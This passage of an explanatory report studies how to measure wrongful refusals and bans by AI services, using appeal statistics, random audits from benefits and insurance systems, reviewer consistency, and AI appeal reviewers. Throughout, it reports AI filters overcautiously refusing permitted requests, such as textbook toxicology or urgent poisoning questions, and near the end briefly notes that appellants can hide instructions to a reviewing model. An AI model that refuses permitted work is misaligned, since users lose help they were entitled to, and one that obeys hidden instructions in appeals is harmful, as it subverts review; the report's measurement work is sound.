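The rise in Anthropic's reversal rate therefore doesn't establish that its bans became less accurate. If most of the 42,000 reversals corrected real mistakes, they do show that tens of thousands of people were wrongly banned, which is serious in itself. The same figures don't usefully limit how high the error rate could be, since they are compatible with as many as 96.9% of bans being wrongful.

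### Reversals as a floor on error

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three researchers at Meta, shows how much can be done with the lower limit alone. The paper considers posts that a platform's software removes, but the reasoning applies equally to refusals. It is purely theoretical and uses no data from Meta.

Estimating the total number of mistakes from appeals requires knowing how appealed cases differ from the rest, but setting a minimum does not. If a platform reverses 47,000 removals because they were wrong, then at least 47,000 removals were wrong, no matter who appealed or why. According to the paper, the selection of cases for appeal can leave this minimum far below the true total but can't push it above.

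The gap between this floor and the true wrongful share varies by case. In the earlier example of one million refusals, genuine corrections put the floor at 0.64%, while the true share was 20%.

The floor becomes a test when a company commits to an error budget, the largest share of wrongful removals it will accept. The company has missed its target if

(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

where *D* is the number of removals, *R* the number of those removals that it reversed on appeal, *b* the error budget, and *ε* the share of reversals that did not correct a mistake.

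In the paper's example, a platform removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. Its error budget is 3%, or 30,000 mistakes. To stay within budget, at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals would have to be non-error reversals, which makes 36.2% the break-even value of *ε*. The platform therefore only has to decide whether more than a third of its successful appeals corrected no mistake, which doesn't require knowing *ε* exactly.

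The same calculation is less conclusive for the Medicare Advantage figures. With an invented budget of 5%, the break-even value is 46%. Missing documents could plausibly account for that many overturned denials, so someone would have to examine a sample of the denials to find out.

#### What belongs in the count

A reversal rate must count only reversals of the removals it is measured against, a method the paper calls cohort accounting. Suppose a platform removes a million posts in spring and eventually reverses 20,000 of those removals. During spring it also clears a backlog and reverses 27,000 removals from winter. A calendar count would show 47,000 reversals for spring and appear to exceed the 3% budget, although only 2% of the spring removals were reversed. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's published counts whether they mix periods in this way.

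Each removal must also count only once, and the reviewer must have used the same evidence, policy and standard as the first decision. These conditions would sort an AI service's reversals roughly as follows.

| Why the company reversed the refusal | Does it count towards the floor? |
|---|---|
| The filter misread a harmless question | Yes |
| The user sent proof of their job and got special access | No, this is new evidence |
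| The company has since allowed a topic that it used to forbid | No, the old rule applied at the time |
| The reviewer made an exception for an unhappy customer | No, this is goodwill |
| The reviewer released a forbidden answer by mistake | No |
| Engineers withdrew a faulty filter and cleared everything it had blocked | Only after checking which blocks were wrong |

To measure *ε*, a company can have other reviewers re-examine a sample of successful appeals against the original standard, without telling them the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues add that one company-wide average isn't enough, because the share may differ by subject, language or product. For example, successful coding appeals could be almost all genuine corrections, while successful biology appeals mostly depend on new credentials.

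The test works before all the appeals are in, because later reversals can only raise the count. If appeals arrive steadily and *ε* is zero, a platform heading for 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 when 64% of them are in, and one heading for 150,000 passes it at 20%. The platform can check every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because it isn't drawing a sample that might be unrepresentative by chance.

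#### Why a quiet check proves nothing

If reversals stay below the budget, the platform has learned almost nothing about its accuracy. The number may be low because few people appealed or because reviewers rejected good appeals. Reviewers may also misread the policy in the same way as the software, and would then uphold the mistaken refusals that result from that misreading.

Sometimes there are too few appeals for the test to show a breach of the budget. If only 2% of removals are open to appeal, reversals can't exceed 2% of removals, so the platform would pass the test with a 3% budget even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues would label such a result "uninformative" and want the platform to set the threshold for that label before it looks at the data. The appeal rate for Anthropic's bans in early 2026 was 3.5%, so the test could not have exposed a breach of a 4% budget even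 if reviewers had reversed every appealed ban.

The check also gives a company an incentive to grant fewer appeals, since doing so avoids triggering it, or the company could set a budget so generous that nothing would breach it. In response, the paper proposes requiring the company to use the same target publicly and internally, and to publish and explain any change.

No such requirement exists yet. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms report indicators of accuracy and error for their automated systems and explain the calculations, but it doesn't make them commit to a target in advance. It also doesn't stop them from defining accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, which a company could raise to 100% by rejecting every appeal. By that definition, Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were 90.7% accurate and Anthropic's bans in early 2026 were 99.63% accurate.

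Agarwal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to violations that a platform misses. If a platform removes one million posts on its own and another 140,000 only after users report them, it caught at most 87.7% of the violations itself. This half of the method would work poorly for a chatbot, because usually only the user who asked for an answer sees it.

#### The trouble with an audit's upper limit

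Agarwal and colleagues built a check that compares reversals with the results of an audit, then showed that it doesn't test the quality of moderation. A company with no declared budget might use such a check. In the audit, reviewers recheck a random sample of removals. If the audit concluded, with 97.5% confidence, that no more than 40,000 of a million removals were wrong, the check would raise an alarm when reversals exceeded 40,000.

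There can't be more genuine reversals than mistakes. So if there are more than 40,000 genuine reversals, there were also more than 40,000 mistakes, and the audit's upper limit was too low. A properly run audit sets its limit too low at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the platform's decisions are, so worse moderation alone can't set off the alarm more often than that.

The difference from a fixed budget shows up when errors triple. (The figures here are invented.)

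| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, out of one million | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Audit's upper limit | 40,000 | 104,000 |
| Genuine reversals | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Do reversals exceed the audit's limit? | No | No |
| Do reversals exceed a 3% budget? | No | Yes |

The audit found the additional mistakes, which raised its limit, so the alarm did not go off. A fixed budget can detect the decline because it does not rise when the audit finds more mistakes.

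If the audit alarm sounds, something is probably wrong with the measurement. The audit sample may have been unrepresentative, the reversals may include other kinds of decision, or too many of them may be non-error reversals. The paper recommends checking first that both sets of records cover the same decisions. The alarm can also sound by chance, especially if a company runs the check in many places. If the risk of a false alarm is at its maximum of 2.5% in each of 20 independent policy areas, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39.7%.

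### Winning by default

Some appeals succeed without anyone looking at the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes between EU users and social media platforms. When a user brings a case within its remit, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default.

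Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. Most of the decisions in it were defaults.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. Of the 9,092 decisions in users' favour, 81% were defaults. Some of those users may well have been right, but a missing file doesn't show whether they were. If 81% of the 47,000 reversals in the Meta example were made for reasons other than error, the floor would drop to about 8,900, far below the budget of 30,000.

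The 59% also needs careful interpretation because it combines opposite kinds of mistake. In more than 2,100 of the reviewed cases, users wanted the platform to take content down, and the centre sided with them 63% of the time, which makes those decisions false negatives. The closest equivalent to a wrongful refusal is a wrongly removed post, and the centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 removals.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Since the platforms decide which content to hand over, the reviewed cases may be very different from the other suspensions. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile. An AI company that deletes blocked conversations before an appeal arrives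 would create the same problem for its own reviewers.

Users who win may still not get their accounts or posts back, because the centre's rulings aren't binding. Platforms don't consistently say whether they have followed the rulings, and counting how many users had accounts or posts restored would require a separate figure.

### Fifty million reversals in Europe

The largest published appeal figures come from the platforms' own complaint systems. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Agarwal and colleagues use this total to show that reversals are common enough to make their test worth running. However, a total for all platforms can't show whether any one platform missed a target.

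Calculating the conceded share, or any limits on the wrongful share, requires the number of decisions that users could have contested as well as the total. This is easy to overlook. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports earlier figures in which users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time. The article says that more than a third of the platforms' moderation decisions were therefore unjustified, but the 35% applies only to the removals that users challenged.

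The European Commission also reports that independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Those bodies handled only about 1,800 disputes, and the announcement doesn't separate reviewed cases from defaults. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, such cases can reveal complaints that a platform wrongly rejected. They can't show how many of the 50 million reversals were mistakes.

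### A checklist for reading a reversal rate

1. **Identify the decision.** Keep single refusals, account bans and harmful content left online apart.
2. **Find the total number of decisions.** Multiply the appeal rate by the reversal rate to get the conceded share. If the publisher gives only the number of appeals, stop there.
3. **Calculate both limits.** With an appeal rate of 5%, they will be 95 percentage points apart whatever the reversal rate is.
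4. **Look for the reasons behind the reversals.** Set aside defaults, new evidence, goodwill and policy changes. If the publisher doesn't separate them, work out how many there would have to be to overturn your conclusion.
5. **Match the dates.** Check whether the reversals belong to the decisions beside them in the table, and how many appeals are still waiting.
6. **Ask who could appeal.** Leave room for users who never received a notice, and for decisions that the company doesn't let anyone contest.
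7. **Before comparing two rates, compare their definitions.** Look for changes in the mix of cases, the levels of appeal, the treatment of partial wins and the method of averaging.
8. **Look for a target set in advance.** Check that the company didn't derive it from its own appeal results.
9. **Don't take a low or falling rate as good news without other evidence.** Stricter reviewers and discouraged users can produce one as easily as a better filter can.

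## Auditing a random sample of refusals

A company can learn little from appeal figures about what share of its refusals were wrong, because nobody has checked the refusals that users didn't appeal. In a random audit, the company draws refusals at random from its complete records, and reviewers judge each one afresh, whether or not the user appealed.

Other ways of choosing cases favour some kinds of refusal. Appeals come mostly from users with a lot at stake, news stories feature the absurd mistakes, and engineers look where they already suspect a fault. If every refusal has the same chance of selection, the wrongful share in the sample differs from the true share only by luck, and a simple formula gives the likely size of that difference. (A company could also review every refusal, but at five minutes each, a million would take one person about 40 years.)

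In the earlier example of one million refusals, a better filter halved the wrongful ones from 200,000 to 100,000, but the published appeal figures stayed the same. A random sample of 1,540 refusals would contain about 308 wrongful ones before the change and 154 after it.

### Mashaw's argument for quality control

*Goldberg v. Kelly* gave welfare recipients the right to a hearing but left it to them to request one. In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974), Mashaw argued that hearings weren't enough for agencies that decide claims in huge numbers. A hearing can correct a denial only if someone contests it, so it doesn't help claimants who don't understand the notice or can't face the process. Mashaw wanted due process to cover an agency's management too, including whether it checks the quality of its decisions and fixes the causes of errors. Claimants who never appeal would then benefit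 from better first decisions.

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, revive the argument and apply it to American state courts. In most civil cases there, an institution with a lawyer, such as a bank or landlord, now faces a person without one. Defendants have the right to a hearing and an appeal, but many can't make real use of either and lose by default. Marcus and colleagues therefore want courts to monitor their own systems for error, and judges to do more to draw out the facts.

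Quality control can't replace appeals, because it gives the individual no say. It also depends on managers who want to find their own mistakes.

### Unemployment benefits

The US Department of Labor began random audits of unemployment payments in 1987, mainly to catch overpayments. It first tested the accuracy of denials ten years later, in a five-state pilot. *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2001) reports the results.

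Every week for about a year, each state randomly selected four monetary, four separation and four nonseparation denials. Monetary denials go to people who haven't earned enough to qualify. Separation denials concern how the job ended, such as when the worker quit without good cause. Nonseparation denials concern continuing conditions, such as looking for work. Investigators read each file, then contacted claimants and employers to check it.

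| | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials investigated | 901 | 1,006 | 1,004 |
| Share that were wrongful | 16.0% | 8.7% | 15.0% |
| Denials that claimants appealed | 7 | 174 | 71 |
| Appealed denials that were wrongful | 0 | 23 | 13 |

Nobody appealed any of the wrongful monetary denials. Most of the appeals claimants filed were against correct decisions, and some of those succeeded. When the states sent in their data, appeals had reversed 50 separation and nonseparation denials, and the investigators considered 30 of those denials correct. If the investigators were right, 60% of the reversals so far overturned correct denials. However, they may have misjudged some of the 30, and 99 appeals were still pending.

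Because the interviews were expensive, the Department of Labor also wanted to know whether reviewing the paperwork would be enough. In each state, about 100 separation and nonseparation denials went through both the full investigation and an existing desk review. Woodbury and Vroman (2000), in *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project*, tried several ways of rescoring the desk review to match the investigators' findings. At best, the desk review flagged 41% of the wrongful denials. It tended to miss errors that were discovered only when someone gave new information.

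The pilot became a national programme, Denied Claims Accuracy, which investigates at least 150 denials of each type per state each year and still includes new interviews. *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025), which covers results up to 2023, reports that 17.68% of monetary denials were improper in 2020, 8.54% in 2022 and 11.26% in 2023. The 2023 estimate is based on 7,469 cases and implies about 161,000 improper denials out of 1.43 million.

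In Georgia, 34.81% of monetary denials were improper, and incorrect wage records accounted for nearly all the errors. In California, investigators found an error in 97.45% of monetary denials, but only 25.58% of the denials were improper. Most of the errors there involved the procedure for considering more recent earnings, in cases where the claimant didn't qualify anyway. Auditors of AI refusals should also record errors separately from improper refusals, because a filter can block a forbidden request for a bad reason.

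A single state's figure is imprecise. Georgia's rests on 146 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 43%.

The U.S. Department of Labor also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the state or an appeal had already corrected. In the pilot, leaving these out reduced the separation rate from 8.7% to 6.4%. An AI company that published both rates would show how many of its mistakes it fixes without an audit.

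### Medicare Advantage denials

The US health department's inspector general reviewed a random sample of 247 refusals by private insurers to approve treatment in advance. The report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), covers denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared the requests with Medicare's rules, and doctors judged whether patients needed the treatment. An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met the rules and should probably have been approved (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

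Appeals from the same year produce a much less precise estimate. According to KFF, patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. By the calculation in the previous section, the wrongful share of all denials was between about 6% and 98.5%. Assuming that unappealed denials were wrongful as often as appealed ones would put the share above 80%, six times the audit's estimate.

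Whenever someone appealed a sampled denial of a request that met the rules, the insurer reversed it. But only about a fifth of these mistaken denials, or 2.8% of all denials, were reversed within three months, so most people with a good case evidently didn't appeal.

A programming fault caused one of the sampled payment denials. The insurer found the fault after the inspector general asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. Fixing such a fault helps people who never appealed, as Mashaw hoped.

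The review probably underestimated wrongful denials, because a panel of three doctors had to agree before a treatment counted as necessary, while one doctor could usually decide that it wasn't. The choice of standard also affected the result. Some insurers required an X-ray before a CT scan, although Medicare's rules didn't, and the HHS Office of Inspector General couldn't tell whether the regulator would allow the extra requirement. An AI company should settle the standard before an audit by telling its auditors to apply the written policy and ignore the filter's safety margin.

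### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random selection alone doesn't make a quality programme useful. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over veterans' benefits, had staff attorneys check a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo so the judge could correct it before the decision went out.

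In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared checked and unchecked decisions among nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. They could treat the programme as an experiment because drafts were chosen for the check at random. Veterans appealed both kinds of decision to the courts at about the same rate, and the courts found fault with both at about the same rate.

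The explanation is that the Board used the reviews to produce an accuracy score, which fell with every error the attorneys recorded. Ho and colleagues found from internal records that meeting the accuracy target was "at cross-purposes with error correction". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, who had been the Board's head of quality review, and colleagues conclude that the programme's real function was to reassure Congress.

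If the prospect of a check had made judges more careful with every draft, checked and unchecked decisions would have improved together, and the experiment's comparison of the two would have missed the effect. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether random samples can measure error, since even a random sample will understate the error rate if the reviewers apply a lenient standard.

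The Board later changed its checks, but GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the Board still hadn't fully examined why common errors occurred. The Board's reviewers were looking each month for types of error that it had defined.

An AI company could easily repeat the Board's mistake. If a filter's manager earns a bonus for keeping the share of wrongful refusals low, that manager shouldn't choose the auditors or write their instructions. The auditors need a separate line of management, and they should have to report the causes of wrongful refusals as well as a score.

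### Drawing the sample

First, the company has to list every refusal in the audit period. The system records when a filter blocks a request or when it switches to a weaker model, but when the model itself declines, the log entry may look like any other answer. Software can search for these refusals, and people can read a small random sample of the answers it didn't flag to estimate how many it misses. Account bans need a separate audit that uses different evidence.

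The company also has to decide what counts as one refusal. If an earlier message in a conversation triggers the filter ten times, counting all ten refusals gives that conversation ten times the weight. Counting only the first is usually better for estimating how many requests the filter gets wrong, but the repeats matter for estimating lost time.

The list the sample is drawn from can be incomplete without anyone noticing. The U.S. Department of Labor compares the number of denials on each state's list with an independent count and warns readers if the gap is unusually large. An AI company could check its list of refusals against its billing or monitoring records in the same way.

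Drawing the sample weekly, as the unemployment programme does, spreads it across changes to the filter. It also lets auditors copy the conversations they need before the company deletes them.

A simple random sample may contain very few refusals in Swahili or about elections. The company can fix this by stratifying, which means dividing the list into groups and drawing a set number from each. Topic, language and type of user (casual users, developers and vetted professionals, for example) are the obvious groupings. To estimate the overall share, the company then has to weight each group by its size:

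wrongful share = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *W* is a group's share of all refusals and *p* is the wrongful share in that group's sample. Suppose auditors review 500 refusals in each of three groups. (The figures are invented, as are the others for AI refusals below.)

| Topic | Share of all refusals | Wrongful in the sample | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 50 of 500 (10%) | 8 points |
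| Biology | 15% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 9 points |
| Elections | 5% | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1 point |

The share of refusals that were wrongful is 18%. Without the weights, it would seem to be 30%, because biology refusals make up a third of the sample but only 15% of all refusals.

### Reviewing the cases

Reviewers who know that a filter blocked a request may defer to it or be eager to prove it wrong. The company can hide the decision by cutting each conversation off just after the request and mixing in requests that it answered, because reviewers will soon notice if every case is a refusal. Reviewers also shouldn't see the filter's score or whether the user appealed.

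Two people should judge each case separately against the written policy, and a third should settle disagreements. The company should keep the original judgments, because they show how much of the result depends on interpretation. Suppose each reviewer finds 20% of the refusals wrongful, and they agree on 88% of cases. That sounds high, but two people who each picked 20% at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

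*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In the same example, the two reviewers agree that 14% of the refusals are wrongful and disagree about another 12%. The wrongful share is therefore between 14% and 26%, depending on how the third person settles the disputes. To narrow that range, the company would need to make the policy clearer, because reviewing more cases wouldn't help.

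Outside experts should recheck a random part of the sample, including cases on which both reviewers agreed. A toxicologist can tell whether a question is in every textbook, and a native speaker can recognise a figure of speech. Their judgments also give an estimate of the reviewers' own errors, which can distort the result in surprising ways. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of wrongful refusals but also call 5% of correct ones wrongful. If the true share is 20%, they will report 20%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. If a better filter then halves the true share to 10%, they will report 12.5%. A company that knows both error rates can correct for them:

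true share = (reported share − 5%) / (80% − 5%)

### How many refusals to review

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the expected wrongful share, *E* is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a share near 20% and a margin of two percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or about 1,540.

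| Expected wrongful share | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A company that doesn't know what rate to expect should use the 50% row, which requires the largest sample. The total number of refusals hardly matters once it is large, so a sample of 1,540 cases is about as precise for 100 million refusals as for one million.

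If two reviewers spend five minutes each on 1,540 cases, the work takes about 257 hours, or six and a half weeks of one person's time. Any large AI company could afford this, though specialists will need longer for hard cases. Separate estimates for ten topics would require about 15,400 cases for a two-point margin in each, or 2,460 for a five-point margin.

Comparing two periods also adds uncertainty. With 1,540 cases in each period and about 20% of refusals wrongful, a change of less than about three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

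### What an audit can miss

Auditors may learn from the same internal guide as the people who label examples for the filter. If that guide treats every question about nerve-agent antidotes as dangerous, while the written policy allows textbook toxicology, the auditors will uphold the filter's mistakes and agree with each other almost perfectly. A language model from the same company may repeat the error too. The outside experts should therefore work from the published policy, without the internal guide. The policy's writers can also add test cases whose answers they have already agreed on.

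Someone who asks how to get into a locked phone may own it or may have stolen it. When the policy depends on the user's intent, reviewers should be able to mark a case "can't tell". If they find 15% of refusals wrongful and can't classify another 10%, the company should report that 15% to 25% of refusals were wrongful.

An AI company could also ask a random selection of these users what they were doing, much as the unemployment investigators telephone claimants. But users can ignore the question or lie, and the company has no employer it can call to confirm their answers. Users' intent also doesn't matter when the policy reserves an answer for vetted users.

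Suppose that one refusal in 1,000 stops someone from getting urgent advice about a poisoning. A sample of 1,540 refusals would contain one or two such cases on average, and about a fifth of samples would contain none. The company should therefore sample refused requests about emergencies separately and review a far larger share of them than of other refusals. Even if reviewers found no mistakes in 300 of these cases, up to about 1% of such refusals could still be wrong. Reviewers should also record how much harm each mistake could do, since an overall percentage gives a blocked limerick the same weight as a blocked question about poisoning.

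Refused conversations can contain private information, such as medical details, trade secrets or confessions, that users didn't write for an auditor to read. Reviewers should see only as much as they need, with names removed, on a system that records access and prevents copying. Removing too much can hide the detail that makes a request harmless, so a reviewer may need to ask for more.

The company could let users opt out of the audit, but this would make its estimate less accurate. If users responsible for 20% of refusals opted out, and auditors found that 20% of the remaining refusals were wrongful, the wrongful share of all refusals could be anywhere from 16% to 36%. Refusals to API customers whose conversations the company doesn't store create the same uncertainty. The company should report how many refusals it couldn't examine and never count them as correct.

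### Combining audits and appeals

An audit can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. If a faulty rule causes 200 of a million refusals, a random sample of 1,540 has about a 27% chance of including any of them. But if 4% of the affected users appealed, reviewers would receive eight similar complaints. Appeals can also include facts that no auditor could find in the conversation, such as proof that a banned firm's access key was stolen.

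The company should use those complaints to direct extra audits. The inspector general's June 2026 report on nursing-home care gives a reason to do so. According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials, and the inspector general was concerned about the denials that nobody had appealed. A random sample of those would show whether the concern was justified. An AI company that saw a similar pattern in coding appeals could sample a few hundred unappealed coding refusals within days. It should exclude these cases from the main estimate, or weight them properly, because it chose the topic in response to complaints.

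The audit can also test the appeals process. In the example of one million refusals, half of the appealed refusals were wrongful, compared with 20% of all refusals. To measure that difference, the company would need a separate sample of appeals, because only about 25 of the 1,540 randomly chosen refusals would have been appealed. The separate sample should include appeals that users lost, so that auditors can find valid appeals that the reviewers rejected.

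When auditors find a wrongful refusal, the company should tell the user and offer to answer the request, even though nobody appealed. It should then search for other refusals with the same cause, as the insurer did with its 163 payment requests.

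## Reviewing appeals at scale

An appeal reviewer has to decide whether one refusal was wrong, usually within minutes, and then answer the person who complained, whereas an audit estimates how many refusals were wrong. The answer to an appeal can depend heavily on the reviewer.

### How much depends on the reviewer

The US Social Security Administration assigns disability appeals to its judges in rotation, so judges in the same office should get a similar mix of claimants. If one judge allows far more claims than another, the difference probably comes from the judges. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) applies this reasoning to 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015, adjusting for the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and other factors. A typical claim had a 42% chance of success before a judge at the 5th percentile of leniency and an 88% chance before one at the 95th.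 The gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles was still 20 points.

Six scholars concluded in 1978 that the outcomes of Social Security disability appeals depended more on who decided a case than on its facts, according to the Cato Institute's *What Should We Do about Social Security Disability Appeals?* Individual judges' approval rates still ranged from 8.6% to 98.2% in the year to July 2026, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*. Those rates aren't adjusted for differences in the cases judges heard, and they include judges with as few as 50 decisions.

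The state examiners who make the first decision differ less. ThinkAdvisor's *RAND Analyst* (2012) reports an estimate by the economist Nicole Maestas that, after adjustment, their approval rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. But Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that for 23% of applicants, the examiner first assigned to the file determined whether they ever received benefits. Later appeals did not undo the effect of that assignment. These applicants tended to be younger and to have mental impairments and low past earnings.

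Some disability claimants overcome a strict judge by persisting. *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2012) found that more than 60% of people denied by a judge got benefits within ten years by appealing further or applying again. An AI company that lets users refile until they draw a lenient reviewer will also reward persistence.

A reviewer's overall reversal rate can also hide uneven treatment. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia‐Gomez, 2023) found that about a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with applicants in one wage group and stricter than average with those in another. A reviewer of AI refusals could be lenient with programmers and strict with patients and still have an ordinary overall rate.

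To detect this, a company can assign appeals at random within each topic and compare reviewers' results. If a reviewer decides 900 appeals a month and reverses about 42% of them, that reversal rate has a margin of error of roughly three points, so a ten-point gap between two such reviewers is unlikely to be chance. The company can also act on the results more easily than Social Security can, because federal law exempts the agency's judges from performance evaluations.

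### What training and second reviews achieve

Starting in 2010, Social Security tried to make its judges more consistent. It introduced new training, gave judges software to compare their decisions with their colleagues', and reviewed outlier judges' past decisions, about 99 cases at a time. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, estimated how these changes affected the rate at which judges allowed claims.

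| Measure | Change in the share of claims allowed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| New training for judges already in post in 2007 | −2.1 |
| New training for judges hired in 2009 and 2010 | −1.3 and −1.8 |
| A focused review of one judge's decisions | −4.5 |
| Judges hired from 2011 to 2015, who started with the new training, compared with those in post in 2007 | −7.3 to −13.9 |

Retraining had a small effect, and personal feedback had a larger one. The last row combines training with a change of people, so it doesn't show the effect of training alone. A focused review of one judge had no detectable effect on other judges in the same office.

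These results show that judges became stricter, not that they became more accurate or consistent. GAO's adjusted estimate of the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges fell only from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, and GAO couldn't establish that the change was statistically significant. The agency ran five kinds of quality review, which cost at least $11 million in fiscal 2016, but it had never evaluated whether they worked. It cut back two of them that year to move staff onto the backlog.

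A trial with food inspectors around Seattle suggests that second reviews are better used to decide what reviewers need training on. *Physician, Review Thyself!*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how researchers randomly chose half the inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks with a random colleague. The pairs took turns inspecting and scored violations separately. According to Stanford Law School, they were inconsistent even when they saw identical conditions. The researchers then based training on the violations that caused the most confusion. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, by contrast, the second check mainly produced a score, and Ho and colleagues found no improvement in the decisions that went through it.

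An AI company could have all its reviewers judge the same 20 appeals each month without seeing one another's answers. When they disagree, a policy specialist would settle the case and add the ruling, with its reasons, to the reviewers' guide. If 18 reviewers spent ten minutes on each case, they would spend a total of 60 hours a month on this, about 2% of their time.

Having two people review every appeal is much more expensive and makes wrongful refusals harder to overturn. In the earlier example, reviewers reversed 80% of wrongful refusals and 5% of correct ones. If two independent reviewers had to agree, they would reverse only 0.25% of correct refusals, but also only 64% of wrongful ones. That tradeoff makes sense for dangerous biology but is very hard to justify for coding.

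### AI reviewers

In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) built an AI reviewer for sellers' appeals against restrictions on a large shopping platform. A human reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a second had then examined it more thoroughly. The AI's task was to match the second reviewer's decision.

Du and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.0 to break past cases into the evidence, the reviewers' checks, what each check implied and the decision. For a new appeal, the system finds similar cases, works out which checks settled them and looks in the file for evidence to support the same checks. If evidence for an essential check is missing, the system requests it, for example the supplier's invoice.

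| Method | Agreement with the second human reviewer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of similar past cases | 37.0% |
| Language model with similar past cases as background | 63.0% |
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| Language model that can ask for more information | 87.5% |
| Full system | 95.8% |

The test set had only 27 cases. The human reviewer had overturned the rejection in 19 of them, so a program that approved every appeal would have scored 70%, about the same as the language model alone. The three highest scores match 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24, not 27, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same cases. With 23 correct out of 24, the true rate of agreement with the reviewer could plausibly be as low as 79%. Part of the improvement came from the scoring, because a request for more information could count as correct when the reviewer had relied on tools that the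 system couldn't use.

In its first four weeks of real use, the system agreed with the human reviewer on 132 of 136 appeals (97.1%). The human had also approved all 47 appeals that the system approved. That is encouraging, but 47 approvals without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and the system and the human could both have been wrong where they agreed.

The study also suggests that second reviews often change outcomes because the second reviewer finds out more. Cases that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.9 checks, compared with 2.0 in the others. Most of the information needed to review a blocked question is already in the conversation, which makes an AI reviewer's job easier, but someone still has to verify claims such as a user's statement that they are a virologist.

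### Whether a second model is a second opinion

In that study, people made the first decisions. When a filter makes them, a second model adds an independent check only if it tends to make different mistakes from the filter.

Suppose the second model wrongly refuses 5% of all allowed requests. If its mistakes were independent of the filter's, it would uphold only 5% of the filter's wrongful blocks. But if both models learned from the same mislabelled examples, it could uphold nearly all of them.

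The company can test for this by running the second model on wrongful blocks that outside experts found in a random audit, and on requests about the same subjects that the filter correctly let through. If the model refuses 40% of the wrongly blocked requests and 5% of the others, its mistakes overlap heavily with the filter's. Human reviewers should judge both sets too, because some requests are hard to judge. If the reviewers also do much worse on the wrongly blocked requests, shared training explains less of the gap.

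A reviewing model from another company may make fewer of the same mistakes as the filter, but it probably learned from much of the same public text, and using it means sending private conversations outside the company. A simpler step is to give the reviewing model the written policy and the whole conversation, but not the filter's verdict. Even with these measures, a trick that fools one model may fool the other. An appellant can also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the text of the appeal.

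### Dividing the work between people and AI

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted by the Council of the EU, platforms that have to handle complaints must have qualified staff supervise the decisions and may not decide complaints solely by automated means. This rule probably doesn't cover refusals in private chats, but it is a sensible standard for bans everywhere.

TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from the professional association for content-moderation staff, notes that platforms mostly limit automation in appeals to setting priorities, making the decisions that affect users least and rejecting people who have abused the system. For an AI service, the division could look like this:

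| Appeal | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday or coding question | Releases clear mistakes within seconds | Review the rest if the user asks |
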